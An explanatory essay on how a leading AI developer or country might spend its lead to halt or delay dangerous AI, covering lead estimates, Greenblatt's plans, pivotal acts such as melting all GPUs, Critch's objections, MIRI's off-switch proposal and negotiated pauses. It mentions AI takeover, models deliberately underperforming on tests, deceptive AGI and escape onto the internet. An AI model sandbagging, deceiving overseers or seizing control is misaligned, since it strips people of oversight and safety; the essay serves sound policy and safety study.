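# Using an AI lead to halt or delay dangerous AI

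## What an AI lead is and how it could be spent on stopping

An AI lead is the number of months by which one developer or country is ahead of the next in AI capability. Some researchers expect that it will become possible to build dangerous AI systems before anyone knows how to make them safe. In that case, they propose that the leader use its lead to stop or slow AI development rather than to finish the safety work. Under some proposals, the leader would force its rivals to stop, and under others it would bargain with them. Under the mildest, it would only slow down while governments hold the rivals back.

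These proposals for spending an AI lead on stopping all assume that dangerous capabilities are close, that alignment is unsolved, and that someone is ahead. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Opinions differ on how close the danger is. The AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, thinks AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years, and its members put the chance that a misaligned system causes human extinction at between 10 and 30 percent. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports both estimates and notes that such numbers are not extreme among AI safety researchers, though scientists as a whole are far from agreeing on them.

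The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the developers that build them. A halt is a stop to the development of more capable AI with no fixed end date. A pause is a stop that one developer, or several together, intend to be temporary. Pacing is weaker than either because capability keeps growing, but more slowly. Much of the public argument in late 2026 has been about pacing, because Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic (the company behind the Claude models), used the word in an essay that September. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he has explicitly said pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress. Two months after the essay, he announced something closer to a pause: Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI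 model over safety concerns*, the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

### A limited stock of time

Six weeks sounds like very little. It matters because a lead is a stock, and every week of slowing down draws on it.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead, meaning that its nearest rival, at its present speed, needs six months to build what the leader already has. If the leader stops and the rival continues, the rival catches up in six months. If the leader continues at half the rival's speed, the lead shrinks by half a month each month and lasts twelve months. In general, a lead of L months lasts L/(1 − r) months, where r is the leader's speed as a fraction of the rival's.

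The formula overstates the advantage of slowing down over stopping. The rival will reach any given level of capability on its own schedule, however fast the leader moves. At full speed, the leader would reach that level L months earlier. Its own restraint can therefore delay the arrival of that level by at most L months, and only if it holds back until the rival gets there. A company with a three-month lead can postpone a dangerous system by three months. To postpone it by ten years, the company has to change what its rivals do, and most proposals in this field try to turn a short lead into a long stop this way.

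The formula is accurate only if the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's, but it probably does. Followers copy the leader, so when the leader slows down, they have less to copy and slow down too. The lead may therefore shrink more slowly than the formula implies.

A developer can also deliberately give up its entire lead. Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, discuss this option in a rough roadmap for a responsible AI company, which another writer condensed in *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*. They call it "self immolation". The company stops scaling up its systems, lets competitors pass it, puts all its resources into safety research and gives the results to the new leader. This would also show governments that the company's warnings about the danger are sincere. Greenblatt and Larsen acknowledge the obvious objection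 that the new leader might not use the research, but warn that companies have a selfish reason to believe it. They think it quite unlikely that any chief executive would agree to the plan.

Measuring a lead in months can also be slightly misleading, because the same number of months represents a larger capability gap when AI is improving faster. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. If other frontier developers have sped up in the same way, a three-month lead now represents roughly the capability gap that a six-month lead did in 2025. The larger gap helps a leader who wants to overpower or outwit its rivals, but it doesn't give a leader more time to negotiate a treaty.

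### How large current leads are

Amodei thought six weeks substantial because, he wrote, US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The usual lead is smaller than these figures. They are an insider's judgement, based on partial information, since Amodei can see his own company's unreleased models but not those of his competitors.

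A US company that stops alone can use only its lead of a few months over the next US company. The longer US lead over China becomes available only if all the US companies near the front stop or slow together, which would take an agreement among them or a government order.

There are more systematic estimates of the gap between the US and China. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* takes that as its baseline and puts China six to seven months behind. But Epoch dates each model by its public release. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese developers seem to release theirs quickly, so comparing release dates probably understates the gap between each side's best systems.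 The ChinaTalk analysis adds about two months for this, which would make the true gap about nine months.

Another way to estimate the lead is to start from compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, calculates that the top US developers have roughly 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese firms rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, that should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, has cut that lead in half, by about six and a half months. ChinaTalk suspects that the full benefit of following is somewhat larger, because a follower can also buy older training data cheaply, read about proven techniques, or steal.

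Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the US lead at one to two years, based on a tenfold advantage in compute. The tenfold figure covers all the computing power in each country, whereas the Institute for Progress counts only what the leading developers can access. The essay also separates leads in compute, models and applications, and predicts that China will do best in applications. A country with somewhat weaker models could still be ahead in putting them into robots, factories and weapons. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in an essay on how US–Chinese competition might look in 2028, describing the democracies' lead in compute as substantial and Chinese developers as "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models.

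These estimates conflict less than they seem to because they measure different gaps. Seven months is roughly the gap between what the two sides have published. Nine months is a guess at the gap between what they have built, and thirteen months is where the gap might settle if China had to do without American work. The gap between what they have built matters most to someone who wants to stop at the frontier, but it is also the hardest to observe from outside.

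These figures all describe the present, but the proposals concern a later time, when AI systems can take over AI research and the danger rises steeply. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario *AI 2027*, polled an audience of about a hundred people, some 40 percent of them employees of frontier AI companies. He asked how far ahead of its competitors a company would be when it had fully automated its own AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up to proceed more safely. Qubit reports that the typical answer was a lead of about three months, of which the company would give up a third, or about one month. A show of hands is weak evidence, but many of the respondents work at the companies in question.

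### Greenblatt's ladder of plans

How much a lead can achieve depends on how long it is and who is willing to act during it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks scenarios by political will, from governments cooperating to almost nobody trying to reduce the risk.

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and let capability grow slowly, under control |
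| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Secure a lead and run a focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then hand over quickly to AI systems |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | Little; the team has limited compute | Get what safety research it can out of the AI systems and prepare a handover that is plausibly safe |
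| E | Almost nobody | None to speak of | Try to raise political will |

The handover in Plans C and D is when humans let AI systems take charge of building their successors, keeping those successors aligned, and making strategic decisions along the way. Greenblatt expects that the handover may have to be quick and "janky" under Plan C.

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover, in which misaligned systems seize control from humans, at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements. Extra time also doesn't explain the whole difference, since governments that manage ten years of international cooperation would understand the danger and act on it in other ways as well. Greenblatt nevertheless concludes, after weighing how likely each situation is, that most effort should go into Plans C and D, and he thinks much depends on the staff and leaders of the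 AI companies.

Some of the estimated leads are too short for these plans. Plan C needs two to nine months. Amodei's "few months" between US companies is near the bottom of that range, and the single month that Kokotajlo's audience expected a company to give up is below it. Plan B needs one to three years, which is longer than most of the estimates above of the US lead over China. Even if China lost every benefit of following the US, the 13 to 14 months that ChinaTalk estimates would barely exceed Plan B's minimum. A US government that wanted a lead of two or three years to spend would therefore have to lengthen the one it has, and the surest way is to hold China back.

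The 2026 roadmap develops Plan C in more detail and considers a wider range of leads, from 1 to 12 months. It also covers the case where the US government regulates its companies as tightly as it can without losing to China or sabotaging Chinese projects. Greenblatt and Larsen advise the company to keep going until its systems would be capable enough to take over AI research and safety work if they were aligned, and then to pause. As *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* reconstructs their reasoning, more capable systems do more safety work per month, so a month of lead is worth more late than early. This assumes that humans can control the systems until the pause. The pause should use most of the lead but leave some for the AI systems, which will need time after the handover. Even so, the roadmap describes takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome of the plan.

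That verdict partly explains why Greenblatt and Larsen also worked on the top rung, Plan A. In July 2026, they and four colleagues published AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which Plan A succeeds and humanity delays superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at almost every intellectual task) until 2040. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it in their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, the US and China make a verified deal to ban runaway growth in AI capability, and researchers get a cautious decade to solve alignment. The leader loses its advantage because all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier.

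### The uses of a lead

Plans A to D all spend time on alignment, and they differ in how they come by it. The proposals to spend a lead on stopping fall into five kinds:

- The leader forces everyone else to stop. Writers on AI safety call this a pivotal act: a single action, usually carried out with the help of AI, that prevents anyone from building uncontrolled superintelligence for a long time.
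- The leader offers to give up its advantage in return for an agreed pause, with some means of verification, so that each party can check that the others are keeping the agreement.
- The leader slows down, but by less than its lead, while its government restricts the rivals' access to chips and to the leader's models.
- The leader deploys only narrow systems, which work in one domain or only answer questions, and withholds general agents, which plan and act on their own across many domains.
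- The leader uses its early view of dangerous systems to show others the danger, in the hope that they will stop of their own accord.

The alternative is to spend the lead on alignment and be the first to build a powerful system that is safe. The leader would still have competitors. In Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap, the AI systems that take over after the handover must still outpace the other projects, give them an alignment solution with low enough overhead that they will adopt it, or stop them through regulation or sabotage. A leader who chooses alignment therefore postpones the question of how to stop the others, hoping to have better AI help by then.

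Whether that bet is sensible depends on how quickly the chance of solving alignment rises with the time spent on it. Greenblatt's estimates imply that ten years, with serious governments, would make a very large difference. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is even more hopeful. He believes AI can be built safely, calls a stop "both infeasible and undesirable", and wants the industry to slow down enough to take care. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful practice can make the risk acceptable, and considers the best practice at Anthropic still woefully inadequate.

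All three would welcome more time for alignment. Other people think alignment cannot be solved within any lead that a company or country is likely to have. In their view, another six months of research changes almost nothing, because the leader ends up with an unsafe system and no lead. People who only want more time can accept a pause of fixed length and count each month as a gain, but those who think the time will never be enough need a stop that outlasts the lead. They therefore have to ask whether each of the five uses would still bind rivals that had caught up.

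## The pivotal act: using AI to stop everyone else from building it

A pivotal act would constrain rivals without their consent, so how soon they caught up would matter much less. The idea comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley. He and his colleagues write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across all intellectual work.

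### Why a careful leader would not be enough

Suppose the leader builds AGI and, against the odds, the system is safe. If the lead is only months, the nearest rival builds AGI too within the year. Others follow, eventually including groups with less money and perhaps less caution. Each of these projects has to either align its system or not run it. If one of them fails badly enough to kill everyone, the leader's care will only have delayed that outcome by months.

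The risk grows with the number of projects that follow the leader. If ten later projects each had an independent 90 percent chance of handling their systems safely, the chance that all ten would do so would be 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. With twenty projects, it would be about 12 percent. A leader that is only careful with its own system doesn't change those odds. On this view, someone has to prevent later projects from building dangerous AI at all, and only the leader has AI strong enough to do it.

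Yudkowsky made the case bluntly in his essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), which the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch quotes at length in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). Yudkowsky pictured a careless follower, Facebook AI Research, destroying the world six months after the leading project succeeded. If someone stopped Facebook, he wrote, an eager open-source project might do it a year later. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, replied to Critch that careful projects will probably be much slower than careless ones. Bensinger expected an AGI system to destroy the world within a few years of AGI's invention unless a pivotal act, or some slower process with the same result, came first.

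A careless follower might not cause a catastrophe, because a leader with safe AGI could use it for defence. In the discussion of Critch's post *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), one reader suggested that the leader's AI could supply vaccines against new viruses, threaten to shut down any AI that attacked people, and broker agreements. The leader's commercial and research advantages might also let it outgrow everyone else. But the reader conceded that safety work could slow the leader until less cautious projects overtook it. The argument for a pivotal act therefore holds only if attack is much easier than defence when both sides have AGI, or if careless projects would overtake the leader anyway. Critch accepts that some later project would probably cause extinction if the world let them all continue, but he disputes what the leader should do about it.

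### What counts as pivotal

The standard definition comes from *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many entries on alignment. It defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, and warns readers not to stretch the term to cover minor work by citing a long chain of consequences. For example, someone who has written a paper on unemployment among truck drivers might argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. A slight effect on an enormous outcome does not qualify, and neither does curing cancer.

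Arbital compares AI research to dealing cards from a deck in which red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are bad ones. The dealing continues until an ace turns up. A card is pivotal if it raises the share of aces that are red from 10 to 90 percent or safely prevents any ace from appearing, but not if it only slows the dealing by 1 percent. By this test, a pause of a few months isn't pivotal either, unless researchers use the time to change the mix of aces.

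In one of Arbital's examples, an AI builds a device for scanning human brains, and the AI's operators use it to run fifty researchers as software at 10,000 times normal speed. A month of lead would give each researcher more than 800 years to work on alignment. They might still fail, but their chances would change so much that Arbital counts the act as pivotal, even though it doesn't stop anyone else from building AI. Most later arguments use the term more narrowly, for acts that stop everyone else. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the term spread quickly after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021, and most people seem to have picked it up from context. A commenter on that post wanted to drop the term, arguing that it nudges people towards heroic actions, which are mostly not how people make complex systems safer.

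Arbital's list of possible pivotal acts relies heavily on a "Task AGI", a system that carries out particular jobs for its operators and has only limited abilities otherwise. Wei Dai called this kind of system a pivotal tool in *AI Safety "Success Stories"* (2019), which compares several ways AI safety might succeed. Its designers would look for a pivotal act for which they could build a much safer AI by limiting it to that act and little else. This is hard, according to Arbital, because most acts worth doing seem to require general intelligence. A system as narrow as Google Maps is safe, but it can't be used to save the world.

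### Ending the "acute risk period"

In 2017 MIRI put a system of this kind at the centre of its view of how things could go well. Its senior staff had come to think that AGI was closer than they had believed, as MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported in the spring. That December, in *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), the institute reasoned backwards from a good outcome to what would have to come before it:

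1. Humanity needs a long stable period in which to work out what future it wants and to solve alignment fully.
2. It cannot have one while an AGI catastrophe could come at any time, so someone first has to end this "acute risk period".
3. Ending it takes a powerful new technology.
4. AGI will probably arrive before anything else that could do the job. The likeliest source of the technology is therefore an AGI that automates a small set of science and engineering tasks.
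5. That AGI should be aligned and should have only the abilities those tasks require.
6. The project that builds it needs a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety, and its developers have to understand how the system solves problems internally.
7. The field therefore has to steer early towards designs that people can understand. MIRI didn't expect most other designs to be alignable afterwards without delays of several years.

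In this scheme, the lead gives the project time to build the tool carefully, and the project then uses the tool to end the race. MIRI also wanted the project to have strong security, closed research, and leaders who would let the technical staff delete the code and abandon everything if necessary. It did not think any existing project met all its conditions.

Bensinger's *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* corrects two misreadings. Some readers took the list as MIRI's plan to build AGI itself, and some read "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI", meaning that developers should do the least safety work they could get away with. MIRI in fact wanted as much safety work as possible and as few capabilities as possible, since each capability is one more thing to align. Bensinger wrote that a good plan should either work or fail safely even if the system turns out much smarter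 than its builders intended.

Issa Rice had asked MIRI for the further explanation it had promised. Rice pointed out that the institute had once favoured building a "sovereign", an AI that would act on its own judgement for humanity's benefit, and had never explained why it now wanted a task AGI first. Wei Dai had made the same complaint. Bensinger acknowledged that some of these topics were sensitive and that MIRI had repeatedly failed to find wording it was comfortable publishing. The public version left out the act that would end the acute risk period.

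### Burning all the GPUs

Yudkowsky's best-known example of a pivotal act is melting all GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run most AI systems. In the version from his debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, quoted in a personal wiki's entry on the pivotal act, an AI builds self-replicating nanomachines that can operate in the open air and uses them only to melt the GPUs.

Yudkowsky offered this as a stand-in, not a plan, to indicate roughly how powerful an AI would have to be to prevent everyone else from building AGI. In the passage that Critch quotes, he contrasts it with the milder idea of letting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to make scientifically literate arguments about everything, which he thought would be "cool" but would stop no one. He concluded that "there are no pivotal weak acts", meaning that any AI powerful enough to stop others from building AGI would also be powerful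 enough to do harm.

He later told Critch that he had also chosen "burn all GPUs" as his example in order to be frank. Any act on this scale is frightening, he said, but people find a proposal less scary when its details are vague. The example's crudeness also makes it easier to reason about, because an AI that destroys every GPU never has to judge which of them are running something dangerous.

Bensinger called it a "toy proposal" and thought it more dangerous than it needed to be. In the discussion under Critch's second post, he suggested using AGI to build accurate, fast-running emulations of human brains and then running thousands of copies of the best available thinkers. This resembles Arbital's fifty researchers, except that some of the copies could monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened.

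### Critch's objections

Critch argues against the plan in which one AGI developer forcibly shuts down all the others. His examples of force include hacking into competitors' systems to destroy their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, and generating mass media campaigns to have them shut down by law. They also include demonstrating such powers and threatening to use them unless competitors stop. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously advocated something like this, and others who joked about it so ambiguously that outsiders could easily be alarmed.

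His main claim is that the intention does harm years before anyone can act on it. Staff change jobs, so rivals will hear of it. They will then see a winner-takes-all contest, fear for their property and even their physical safety, and take more risks to build the AI first. Other institutions will find the developer hard to trust and not want to work with it.

To carry out the plan, the company needs employees who are willing to be adversaries of the rest of the world. As the team grows, its members know each other less well, and a new colleague who voices doubts starts to look like a possible defector. The chief executive also has reason to be nervous about employees who are willing to oppose everyone else. In the second post, Critch imagines one of them forming his own idea of the greater good and slipping out with a thumb drive to use an AGI against the company. If the team gets a powerful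 system, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut the project down or defend themselves, which makes a rash decision more likely.

*Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics* also illustrates the effect on racing with a simple model. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race. Racing causes a catastrophe with probability p, which both value at −1, while a world in which neither races is worth 0. The first to build safe AI gets u₁, and the other gets a smaller payoff, u₂. The model represents the pivotal act by assuming that whoever builds safe AI first immediately controls all other AI development, so the world runs the risk p only once.

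Take p = 0.2, u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0.5 for illustration, and suppose the rival is already racing. Staying out is worth −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. Joining gives the developer an even chance of coming first and is worth −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.4. Joining adds no danger, because the world takes one gamble either way, so it is the better choice at any p below 1. If nobody can stop the second project, however, joining means the world takes two gambles. The chance that both go well is 0.64, so joining is worth only −0.36 + 0.64 × 0.75 = 0.12, and the developer does better to stay out.

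The model supports Critch by showing that a credible pivotal act removes a reason for restraint. But it also shows the benefit that the act's defenders want. With two racers, the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if the winner can stop the loser and 36 percent if it can't. However, the model holds p fixed, and Critch fears that desperate competitors would raise it.

Critch also thinks the argument for a pivotal act is invalid. The danger from later projects doesn't imply that the first group should use its AGI to destroy those projects' hardware, because people outside the group can help. He says that well before AGI, a company will develop surprising capabilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders, who can help bring in regulation.

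He does argue that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in emergencies, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet. These could perhaps include electromagnetic pulse devices that disable chips without a nuclear explosion. But he objects to AGI developers planning the destruction themselves, and to their entrusting it to an AGI that may be deceptive.

Critch's alternative, developed in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, is a "pivotal process" in which many actors bring about the decisive change together. His example is an "AI immune system" that combines a far more secure internet with a network of pulse emitters able to shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it. The world would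 then change piece by piece, and no laboratory would give its rivals reason to fear a sudden attack. Critch thinks this is safer and more feasible, though he does not predict that humanity will manage the coordination.

### How his critics replied

Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use on countries that refused. He thought Critch had described a world dictatorship and left out the frightening parts. That is a little harsh, since Critch had presented the immune system as a placeholder. But the process view's main example does need a lot of coercion once someone fills in the details, and that is a real difficulty for the view.

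The example also has technical problems. In a long exchange about computer security, one commenter described the tradeoffs in building a detector of rogue AI. An imprecise detector either shuts down ordinary computers or misses rogue systems, depending on how quick it is to act. A precise detector that is never updated would face new kinds of AI that its builders never tested it on. Frequent updates would solve that problem but give attackers a way in, through the people and software that supply them. A leader that performed a pivotal act and then tried to police the world's remaining computers would face the same problems.

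Several readers denied that supporters of pivotal acts were committing a fallacy. One wrote that these supporters are more pessimistic than Critch about whether evidence will move global institutions, and added that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." This seems right. Critch shows that a leader need not do everything itself if outsiders can be persuaded in time, but whether they can be is a question of politics rather than logic. The same reader agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive unilateral action has downsides.

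Bensinger replied that making an AGI project safer in itself might not make the world safer. When the US drug regulator blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the potential harm from faulty tests but increased the harm from the disease. Extra partners and procedures might similarly make a careful AGI project less dangerous but delay it until a careless one wins. He also objected to the stigma that he thought Critch was encouraging, arguing that even someone who sees only a 10 percent chance that humanity will need a pivotal act should want people to have thought carefully about one. Another commenter put the chance that a planned pivotal act will be the solution at 2 to 5 percent, and Bensinger had about the same confidence in pivotal processes.

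A different reply was that the developer's intentions hardly matter, because once the developer has an aligned AGI, the AGI will advise it on whether to act alone and talk it out of a bad plan. This doesn't answer Critch's objection, which is that the developer's rivals and recruits will react to the plan long before there is an AGI to consult.

The comment that comes closest to reconciling the two sides treats technical and political ability as a trade-off. A group with unlimited ability of one kind would need none of the other. Any realistic strategy needs some of each, and the less it has of one, the more it needs of the other. Critch liked this framing.

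### MIRI's turn to an international halt

MIRI has since moved a long way towards a political approach. In mid-2023 it began to shift its work to policy and communications. The release of ChatGPT had made policymakers more willing to discuss extinction, and MIRI now thought governments were more likely to restrict the development of smarter-than-human AI.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out the new position of MIRI's Technical Governance Team. It describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rates each on four dangers.

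| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries jointly build the ability to stop AI development, then use it | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The US races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Governments leave most decisions to AI companies | High | High | Mid | Mid |
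| Threat of Sabotage | Countries keep each other's AI weak by threatening or attacking projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Loss of control means AI takeover, which MIRI expects to end in extinction. Lock-in means the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a lasting global dictatorship. These ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements.

Of the four scenarios, the US National Project is the closest to a pivotal act, because one country would use its AI to control everyone else's. Barnett and Scher base the scenario on proposals by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and by Amodei. MIRI rejects it mainly because the US would be racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to steer it. The 2017 strategy depended on an AGI that its builders could align and understand, and MIRI thinks the field is on course to build a superintelligence that its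 builders can neither align nor understand.

Other powers would also probably try to stop the project by sabotage or war. The US might not know how large its lead was, since models can deliberately underperform on tests. MIRI's *Summary*, an informal account from about April 2026 of the four scenarios, adds that even if the US beat every other country to superintelligence and used it to dominate them, the AI systems would end up with the power, either immediately or eventually.

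Critch objected that a plan to seize control provokes rivals, and MIRI now makes a similar point about states. MIRI's deeper objection is that it no longer sees a prospect of having an obedient AGI soon enough, whereas Critch's arguments would apply even if the leader's AGI were perfectly obedient.

MIRI instead wants governments to act in two stages. They would first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor AI development and shut it down. MIRI thinks that people who doubt the danger of extinction could support this step, because the same powers would help against terrorism and other threats. The second stage, the halt itself, would begin when there was the political will and last until researchers could justify confidence that it was safe to continue. Barnett and Scher say this might take decades. Monitoring would rely mainly on the specialised chips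 that AI requires. Few companies can make these chips now, and monitoring will work much less well if the supply chain spreads before governments act.

Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt is difficult to implement, delays the benefits of AI, and isn't a complete strategy. They rate its risk of lock-in as middling, because somebody has to control the switch. In the 2026 account, MIRI instead calls the risk relatively low if countries build the switch together, but more severe if they halt only after one of them has gained a decisive advantage.

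A national lead still has a use under this approach. MIRI suggests that if the US were confident that other countries' AI was not yet dangerous, it could pause at home first and use that as leverage for a global pause. But MIRI thinks an international pause from the start would probably be safer and politically easier.

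## Trading the lead for an agreed pause

A leader can also offer to give up its lead in exchange for its rivals stopping. A leader that stops alone can pause for at most the few months of its lead, while a pause that its rivals join lasts as long as the agreement does. MIRI's idea of using an American pause as leverage for a global one is a version of this, and the AI Futures Project has worked out another in much more detail.

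The trade requires the rivals' consent, but not the extraordinary AI that a pivotal act would need. Rivals have some reason to consent, because a country that expects to lose a race would rather call it off. The further behind they are, the more they gain from a leader's offer to stop.

### What the leader can offer

The leader's simplest offer is to halt its own AI development, which spares the rival from facing a superintelligence that someone else controls. The leader can also offer access to its research, models or chips, and a share of the wealth that safe AI might later produce.

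The Carnegie Endowment (2026) discusses a "chips for safety" deal, in which the US would ease its export controls on advanced chips and China would commit to stronger safety measures. At the two governments' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. The talks made no meaningful progress.

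Chips are awkward to trade, though, because they make the rival faster and the leader can't easily get them back if the deal fails. A halt loses the leader time but doesn't speed up the rival.

The leader also has to decide whether to stop before anyone has signed an agreement. Stopping could show that it is sincere, because a government secretly set on winning would be reluctant to give up months of its lead. But the strength of the signal depends on how much of the lead it gives up. A rival would learn very little from a six-week delay to a training run, like the one Anthropic has announced, if the company's other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay would then push dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days.

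A longer stop would be more convincing, but the rival might use it to catch up, and might delay signing because its position was improving every month. The rival would gain less from the stop if, as Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox, Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress.

### A worked example

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence. Winning is worth 100 to a country and losing is worth 20, unless the race ends in a catastrophe, which is worth 0 to both. If they agree to stop racing, each gets 60 unless a catastrophe still occurs. The risk of that is 5 percent, so the deal's expected value to each country is 0.95 × 60 = 57.

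Suppose the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning. If nothing goes wrong, it expects 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84 from the race. Let c be the chance that the race ends in catastrophe. Racing is then worth 84(1 − c) to the leader, which prefers the deal only when this is less than 57, or when c is above about 32 percent. The follower expects only 36 from the race even if c is zero, so it prefers the deal however safe it thinks racing is.

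| Leader's chance of winning | Race is worth to the leader, if no catastrophe | Race is worth to the follower, if no catastrophe | Leader prefers the deal if it puts the risk of racing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 60 | 5% |
| 60% | 68 | 52 | 16% |
| 80% | 84 | 36 | 32% |
| 100% | 100 | 20 | 43% |

A country with a larger lead therefore has more to trade but less reason to trade it. A leader that is certain of victory will trade its lead only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is above 43 percent. In an even race, both sides want the deal whenever racing is riskier than the deal itself.

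These thresholds are high, even for people who worry a lot about AI. A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would still narrowly prefer to race if it put the risk at 30 percent, the top of the AI Futures Project's range for extinction. The deal may also be riskier than the example assumes. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if the world adopts his group's plan. With that figure, the deal is worth 51 and this leader's threshold rises to 39 percent.

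However, the two sides don't have to split the gains evenly. If racing carries a 20 percent risk, it is worth about 67 to the leader and 29 to the follower. A deal that gave them 72 and 48 would be worth about 68 and 46 after accounting for the deal's 5 percent risk, so both would be better off. In this example, some split beats racing for both sides whenever racing is riskier than the deal. The main difficulty is agreeing on a split and trusting that it will last.

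With the same numbers, stopping first can go wrong. If a pause cuts the leader's chance of winning from 80 to 60 percent, the leader's threshold falls to 16 percent, which makes it much keener to sign, but the follower's prospects improve from 36 to 52. Once the follower's chance of winning passes about 46 percent, it too will want the even deal only if it thinks racing is dangerous.

### Coordinated pausing between companies

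Alaga and Schuett proposed an early scheme of this kind for companies in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Under the scheme, all frontier developers stop certain work whenever one of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous capability in a model. The developer that makes the discovery stops training and deploying that model and others like it, restricts access to similar models it has already released, and withholds related research. It or a third party notifies the other developers, who do the same. Work resumes only after someone has analysed the capability and the developers have put adequate precautions in place.

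Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what holds the developers to the scheme:

- Pausing is voluntary, and only public pressure makes developers do it.
- The developers agree in advance to pause together under certain conditions.
- The developers hire the same auditor to test their models, and all agree to pause if any model fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

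A scheme like this lets the leader raise the alarm without losing its lead, if its rivals stop too. The leader will usually be the one to raise it, because the most capable models will probably show dangerous capabilities first. But the rivals only have to stop work on "similar" models, and Alaga and Schuett leave open how to measure similarity. A company six months behind might have no model similar enough to have to stop work on, and could spend the pause catching up.

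Alaga and Schuett also leave open how dangerous a capability has to be to trigger a pause. In an expert survey they cite, 93 percent of 51 respondents agreed that developers should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but that statement is easy to agree with because it leaves "sufficiently" undefined. The obstacle they stress most is antitrust law, since competitors who jointly hold back their products can look like a cartel. They suggest that sending the warnings through an auditor, an industry body or a regulator might avoid part of the problem.

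### The terms of Plan A

In Plan A, the deal between the US and China in *AI 2040*, states make the same trade. The AI Futures Project presents the deal as a recommendation and its consequences as predictions. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, ten years earlier than it does in the scenario.

ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* sets out the timetable. In 2029, the United States and China pause the development of new models but keep using existing ones. By 2030, most countries have joined a consortium. Capability then rises in stages until 2035, capped at the level of top human experts, and stays there until 2039 while researchers work on alignment. From 2040, governments relax the cap if the evidence of safety is good enough.

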